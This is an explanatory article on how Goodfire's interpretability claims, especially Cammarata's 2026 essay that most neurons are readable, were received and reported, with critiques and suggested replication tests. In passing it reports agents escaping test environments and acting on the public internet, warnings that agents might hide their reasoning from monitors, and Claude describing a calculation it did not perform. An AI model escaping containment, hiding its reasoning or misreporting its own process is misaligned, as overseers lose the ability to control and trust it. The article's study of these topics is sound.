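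The phrase "brain surgery" did not necessarily make readers trust Goodfire's product. In 2024, Nanna Inie and colleagues tested a related question by showing 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products, some in human or biological terms and others in plain technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with the humanlike descriptions, although the effect varied with the product.

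Describing a language model as having "internal thoughts" could even reduce trust in it. In an experiment published in 2025, Clara Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people what mental states a language model had, then let them revise their answers to a task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model had experiences, such as feelings, took its advice slightly less often, while those who thought it was intelligent took it more often.

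### When an explanation makes mistakes harder to see

Explanations may pose a greater risk to customers who use interpretability tools than to people who only read about them. In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see how the model weighed each fact about an apartment, while others saw only its estimate. Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's estimates but made them worse at spotting its large mistakes, such as its price for an odd apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

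Trained professionals can also be misled. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools for explaining models, and surveyed 197 of them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts meant, and many trusted the tools too much. These older tools were simpler to read than a list of thousands of features.

With language models, the explanation is usually a paragraph the model writes itself. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model, with or without an explanation. The explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

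Interpretability research can improve public understanding by making readers more suspicious of a chatbot's account of its own reasoning. Batson told Fortune (2025) that Claude sometimes answered an easy question almost instantly and then described a calculation, although his team found no evidence inside the model that it had done one. Readers should also be careful about replacing the chatbot's account with a feature label, since another language model probably wrote the label.

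None of these experiments used a startup's product. A more direct test would be to give one group of engineers a faulty model and its active features, give another group only the model's answers, and count how many in each group found the fault. Goodfire could run this test with its own customers.

### What the founders explain at length

Goodfire's founders have given the public some good explanations of their field. In August 2024, the month of the "brain surgery" announcement, McGrath and Balsam spoke on The Cognitive Revolution for almost two hours. The host, Nathan Labenz, told listeners at the start that he had made a very small investment in the company.

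McGrath explained polysemantic neurons using an imaginary neuron that responds to both car wheels and cats' ears. He argued that decoding a model might be hopeless if every neuron responded to everything, but that two to four things per neuron suggests a manageable structure. He compared earlier researchers to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who drew neurons one at a time under a microscope, and sparse autoencoders to machines that sequence DNA in bulk.

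He also said he had helped start Goodfire because one of the great questions about interpretability was what it was good for, and he thought a company was the best way to find out. That is far more tentative than announcing the first product to put interpretability to practical use. But the interview conveyed optimism as well as caution. McGrath called sparse autoencoders the main breakthrough of the previous year and a half, and Balsam was sure that the field was on the right track. The unfavourable comparisons of sparse autoencoders with prompts and probes appeared within seven months.

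Goodfire has also taught through demonstrations. In its Paint with Ember program, anyone could brush a concept such as a pyramid or a dragon's wings onto part of a canvas, and an image model would draw it there. The program shows more vividly than an article could that a model's internal patterns can correspond to recognisable things. It shows less about how many patterns don't, because Goodfire chose the concepts on offer.

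A demonstration from the nonprofit Transluce shows how to teach people more by explaining a model's mistake. Language models used to answer that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had recorded which texts most strongly activated the parts of a small Llama model and trained another AI to summarise the results. When the model made the mistake, some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In dates and Bible verse numbers, 9.11 comes after 9.9. After the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

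Yudkowsky, who was at the demonstration, applauded hard. He and Soares also told their readers that an engineer could easily have fixed the same fault in a five-line program, and that nobody was any closer to knowing how language models converse.

Researchers at frontier developers also give long interviews, such as Nanda's with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. People who listen to these or watch Goodfire's Stanford lectures are probably already interested in AI. Someone who sees only a headline about brain surgery is less likely to look for a two-hour talk that corrects it.

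### A survey nobody has published

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested how an interpretability startup's publicity changes what people believe. General polls about trust in AI can't show this effect, because most respondents have probably never heard of these companies, and their answers depend on everything else they have read about AI.

Researchers could cheaply test whether such claims mislead non-specialists by randomly assigning people to read Goodfire's April 2025 announcement, the same announcement with a sentence about its limits, or an unrelated article. They would then ask whether engineers can read everything that ChatGPT is thinking, whether outside scientists have confirmed the tools' accuracy, and whether a model is proven safe if such a tool finds no problems. If 40% of the people who read the unrelated article got the first question wrong, the researchers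 would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those who read the announcement.

The middle group's results would be the most useful to Goodfire, because if one sentence about limits removed most of the misunderstanding, the company could easily add it to every announcement. Researchers could repeat the test with newer publicity, including news stories about Cammarata's October 2026 essay. They could also ask the same people again a month later, when participants may remember the surgery but not the sentence about its limits.

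## How was a startup's claim of readable neurons received in 2026?

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most of the neurons in a modern language model. Some OpenAI staff thought it might be a historic discovery. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, and some critics said it changed little or gave the public the wrong idea.

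Cammarata is probably right that more neurons are readable than the field believed in 2023. But nobody outside Goodfire appears to have checked how many are, and much of the argument is about what "readable" means. This is one claim by one company, so it can't show how startups' claims are usually received.

### Cats, cars and the letter V

Cammarata helped to spread the view he now disputes, that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. In 2020 he and several colleagues, led by Chris Olah, published a paper on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, they presented its neuron 4e:55, which responded to both cats and cars, as a textbook case of such mixing.

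To find out what a neuron responded to, researchers at the time often had a program draw the image that activated it most strongly. InceptionV1 had trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the drawings, and researchers thought they were looking at an animal neuron. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report from the following day, Cammarata's team made the program stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron. The team also looked for images that suppressed it.

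Foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train activated the neuron. Wheels, balls and round faces suppressed it. Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle both contain. He wrote that he had looked at the same grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing the pictures might have in common.

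The flames and the bullet train are the best evidence for the V-shape explanation, which predicts that they will activate the neuron even though they are neither cats nor cars. A harder test would compare a flat-faced Persian cat with a bare V on a white page. If the cat activated the neuron more strongly, the V shape couldn't be the whole explanation.

The 2020 paper also described a circuit, a set of connected neurons, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing car information in an unlikely place to save room, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now thinks the "dog" neurons detect anything that faces the camera symmetrically, and that no later part of the network uses the supposedly hidden car information. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind. His reinterpretation weakens the original evidence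 for superposition, but it concerns an image model and doesn't affect the examples researchers have reported in language models.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron picks up new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture, though each step makes sense.

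A person can connect almost any two things in enough steps, so if a chain of associations makes a neuron orderly, it is hard to think of a neuron that wouldn't qualify. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron whose responses run from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli, through other yellow things, round things and animals in flower fields.

One way to check is to save copies of the model throughout training and see whether the neuron acquired its meanings in that order. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and says the idea has held up everywhere he has looked. He made another check on a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. This is more convincing than a clever description, because the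 decoded text could have contained anything.

Some of Cammarata's other descriptions are much harder to test. One, which thezvi quotes, is of a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. A description like that may be exactly right, but a reader would want to know how many other descriptions fit the same texts.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. According to Leiphone, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated concepts together when it has too few neurons, each of those 10 should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, each responded to a broader range of similar things. For example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle.

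He found a similar result when he trained an improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. These are real experiments that could have produced the opposite results. But image models organise simpler material than language models do, and the public claim that attracted the most attention was about language models.

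### From 1.7% to 90%

Three percentages supported that claim. The first comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, the second from his recent return to the same model, and the third from Goodfire's audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table draws on Cammarata's essay, Hindustan Times and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

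| | 2023 project | New check of the same model | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | Roughly 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons, all 307,200 of them | Neurons, a random sample of 500 | Neuron "poles" |
| Test | GPT-4's description had to score well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Modern AI tools | Newer tools |

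In 2023, GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to detect. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activity, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. The 1.7% comes from what Cammarata calls the project's most generous measure. By another of the project's measures, the figure was about a fifth as large. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8.

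Those figures partly reflect GPT-4's ability to explain neurons. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that more capable models wrote better ones than less capable models. The researchers also warned that a neuron might represent several concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. In the essay, Cammarata mainly argues for the second possibility.

The 2026 audit used a more forgiving test than the 2023 method. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to steam engines and other voyages. Under the 2023 method, the description "the *Titanic*" would have scored lower because it predicted no activity for steam engines. The 2026 audit could count steam engines as a related offshoot and pass the neuron.

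A "pole" is one direction of a neuron's activity. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can go well below zero as well as above it, and the two directions can mean different things, as with V shapes and round shapes in the image model. If every neuron has two poles and 90% of all poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job in each direction, and those two jobs may differ. This matters little for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons barely go below zero.

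thezvi was therefore right that the field did not get an "apples-to-apples" jump from 1.7% to 90%. The rise from 1.7% to 70% is a fairer comparison because the model is the same, but the tools and the test still changed.

### What counts as one meaning?

A sample of 500 neurons may sound small for a model with 307,200. If Cammarata drew it at random, though, the 95% margin of error is only

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

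or four percentage points. Had he judged every neuron in the model by the same standard, he would probably have got a figure between 66% and 74%. A sample ten times as large would cut the margin to a little over one point, and the critics would have no reason to change their minds.

The standard matters far more. Suppose 200 of the 500 neurons respond to exactly one thing, 150 have a main meaning with related offshoots, and 150 respond to things with no obvious connection. A strict judge would say 40% have a single meaning, and a lenient one would say 70%. These numbers are invented, but it is easy to imagine two reasonable people differing by 30 points over neurons like the one for "do it yourself".

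Cammarata says much of this himself in a long note to the essay. He explains that the share of neurons with one job depends on how much weak activity the researcher counts, how deep in the network the neuron is, and what the researcher regards as one thing. He would have preferred to leave out an overall score, but early readers felt lost without one. He also says that about 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, based on strong activity in fairly small samples. This standard is even looser, since a neuron with two related jobs would pass.

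Weak responses can make up most of a neuron's activity. A neuron might fire at strength 10 on 10 texts about the *Titanic* and at strength 1 on 1,000 texts about other ships. Someone who looked only at the strongest responses would call it a *Titanic* neuron, but other ships account for 1,000 of its 1,100 units of activity. In Cammarata's experience, weak responses are usually to related things, as they are here, but that may not be reliable enough for a safety check.

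Another problem is that people are good at finding a common thread once they start looking for one. Researchers could measure this by mixing the texts from two unrelated neurons, presenting them as one neuron, and counting how often a judge still finds a single meaning. If judges do so for a fraction *f* of these fakes, and pass every neuron that really has one meaning, then an observed 70% implies a true share of

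(0.7 − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 10%, the true share is 67%, so the result hardly changes. If *f* is 30%, the share falls to 57%. Either figure would still be far above what the field expected in 2023, so Cammarata's main point could hold up despite considerable criticism of his numbers.

### The enthusiasm

The essay came out when people in AI badly wanted good news about oversight. Over the summer, leading companies' agents had escaped their test environments and caused trouble on the public internet, often before the companies noticed. Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile*, a Romanian account of a Business Insider article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned in September that agents might now be able to hide their real reasoning from the people monitoring it.

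An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote the most widely repeated praise: "I think this may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". Hindustan Times quoted the whole sentence. Leiphone omitted "I think" and "may be" and reported that an OpenAI researcher had declared the essay a major moment. roon also mentioned that Cammarata, whom he knew, had told him about the work beforehand.

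Dean W. Ball, whom thezvi also lists as working at OpenAI, wrote in a short post that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. The post did not include the warning he gave in his essay for Hyperdimensional, that Cammarata "may well not be right", or might be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows.

The Information reported that Altman was interested in Cammarata's work during the takeover talks. His interest suggests that OpenAI's leadership thought the work could be valuable, but it is not evidence about neurons. The dates also don't show that Goodfire timed the essay to influence the talks, or that OpenAI's staff praised the essay because of the talks.

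thezvi called the essay a solid contribution, though overstated in places, and thought some of the hype had got out of hand. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quoted, named Leo Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine.

### Nanda, Potts and Hilton

Nanda objected that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of his examples still seem to have more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

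His other objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect label. In a deliberately silly example, he told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to seize power when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting groups of three or more. An inspector can't tell from a list of labels which of those combinations matter.

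Cammarata's partial answer is that a network is like a crossword, in which every solved clue helps with the ones around it. Researchers can trace which neurons influence which and ignore the rest of the 47 billion pairs. He also expects that nobody will find a single neuron for deception. He thinks the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour probably have a fine structure that researchers will have to map before they can understand it. He and Nanda seem fairly close on that point.

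They differ on whether the understanding will add up. Suppose that some behaviour depends on 20 neurons, and that a researcher's explanation of each has a 90% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 explanations are right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If the crossword comparison holds, the mistakes won't be independent, because a wrong explanation will clash with its neighbours and someone will notice. Researchers can't test this by measuring the percentage of neurons that are readable, but they can use their explanations to predict what a model will do in a new situation and count how often the predictions are right.

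Potts was harsher, calling the essay little more than a hunch and saying it didn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), an account of MIT Technology Review's reporting. "Hunch" seems fair for the largest claim, that understanding neurons might be most of what the field needs, which Cammarata himself labelled "highly speculative". The word is too dismissive of the retraining experiments on InceptionV1.

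Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure looks more like a judgement than a measurement, and it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% because the two figures describe different things. A person could understand nearly every neuron individually and still not know how they work together.

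But Hilton's complaint was about the public, and he has a point. Few people who read that 90% of neurons have one main function will guess that a leading researcher could accept that number and still think the field understands close to nothing. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the essay was not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also thought the field lacked optimism and could use some.

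### Which caveats reached the public?

The essay's full text contains most of the warnings a careful reader would want. Goodfire labelled it "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", and Cammarata called the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary. The title and subtitle are much bolder. The subtitle reads "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", without calling the work preliminary or mentioning the dispute over what understanding a neuron means. The essay is 26,000 words long and takes more than an hour to read, so many people must have stopped long before the notes.

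Cammarata went further on social media, predicting that researchers would achieve even the field's most ambitious goals before they were most urgently needed, and perhaps soon. His post began with "I now think" but left out the essay's caveat, "highly speculative". Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215*, a newsletter for general readers, quoted the post and said that AI was probably much less likely to kill everyone because someone had more or less worked out how to read its mind. It added "if he's right" a few paragraphs later.

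Leiphone made the clearest numerical error. It announced in its headline that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. The essay gives the figure 99–100% for the last layer of an improved InceptionV1, and Leiphone's own article correctly applied the number to the last layer of modern image models. But someone who read only the headline would have thought the result applied to AI in general, including chatbots, for which even Cammarata claimed only about 90%.

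Hindustan Times instead used the lower figure of 70%, said it came from a random sample of 500, and named the old model involved. It also told readers it was too early to know whether the approach would work on frontier models. Cammarata had claimed similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but he hadn't yet published the details, so the newspaper was right to be more cautious.

Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* described the essay to Spanish readers as an ambitious hypothesis backed by experiments, not as a definitive demonstration. The Romanian headline quoted a "researcher" as saying "hard to overstate", but the article identified the speaker as Andrew Curran, an AI analyst. His full remark was that it was hard to overstate how big this *could* be.

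The table shows where readers could find the main caveats.

| Caveat | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| The essay is a hypothesis | IBTimes UK, Xataka |
| The language-model audit is preliminary | IBTimes UK |
| The result depends on what counts as one meaning | IBTimes UK, as Nanda's objection |
| The 99–100% is for the last layer of image models | Leiphone, in the article but not the headline |
| Combinations of neurons may matter | Hindustan Times, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* |
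| The work has not had peer review | HeadTopics |
| Technical results are still to come | IBTimes UK, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* |

Journalists repeated general warnings more often than specific ones. Several quoted a sceptic or wrote that the work was unproven, which takes one sentence. Explaining that the audit counted poles, or that a neuron could pass with several related meanings, would have taken a paragraph. IBTimes UK used the phrase "neuron poles" but did not define it. Readers could therefore learn that experts disagreed without learning that the disagreement was largely about a definition.

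### The correction and the missing paper

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. He had originally written of neuron 4e:55 that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". According to HeadTopics, he clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

The revision doesn't undermine his broader argument, since a shared shape is still a reason for the network to put cats and cars together. But it partly supports Nanda, because the essay's most famous example now illustrates the dispute over the definition. If the neuron detects cats and cars as well as V shapes, whether it has one meaning or two depends on how the observer describes it.

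By then the simpler version had been circulating for two weeks. Leiphone had quoted Cammarata as saying that the neuron doesn't recognise cats or cars at all, a claim he later corrected. Scientists often refine a claim after criticism, and publishing online let Cammarata do it quickly, but people who had read about the neuron in mid-October had no particular reason to check for a correction.

Goodfire has promised a technical companion paper with more detail on large language models such as Kimi K3, but doesn't appear to have published it yet. The paper that Booth covered on 5 November is about using signals inside a model to discourage cheating, and doesn't include the missing evidence for the audit. No outside team appears to have repeated the audit.

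Some earlier work supports studying neurons directly. Circuits built from a language model's neurons can be as small and accurate as those built from SAE features, if researchers measure the neurons at the right point in the calculation. Neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, whether or not 90% of their poles have one main function.

Repeating the GPT-2 XL check would take little effort. The model is public, and OpenAI released its 2023 explanations for every neuron, along with the code that scored them. Three judges spending five minutes on each of 500 neurons would need about 125 hours in total. They could work without seeing one another's answers, with some fake neurons mixed in, and report both a strict and a lenient count. Goodfire could help by publishing the 500 neurons Cammarata examined and the meaning he gave each.
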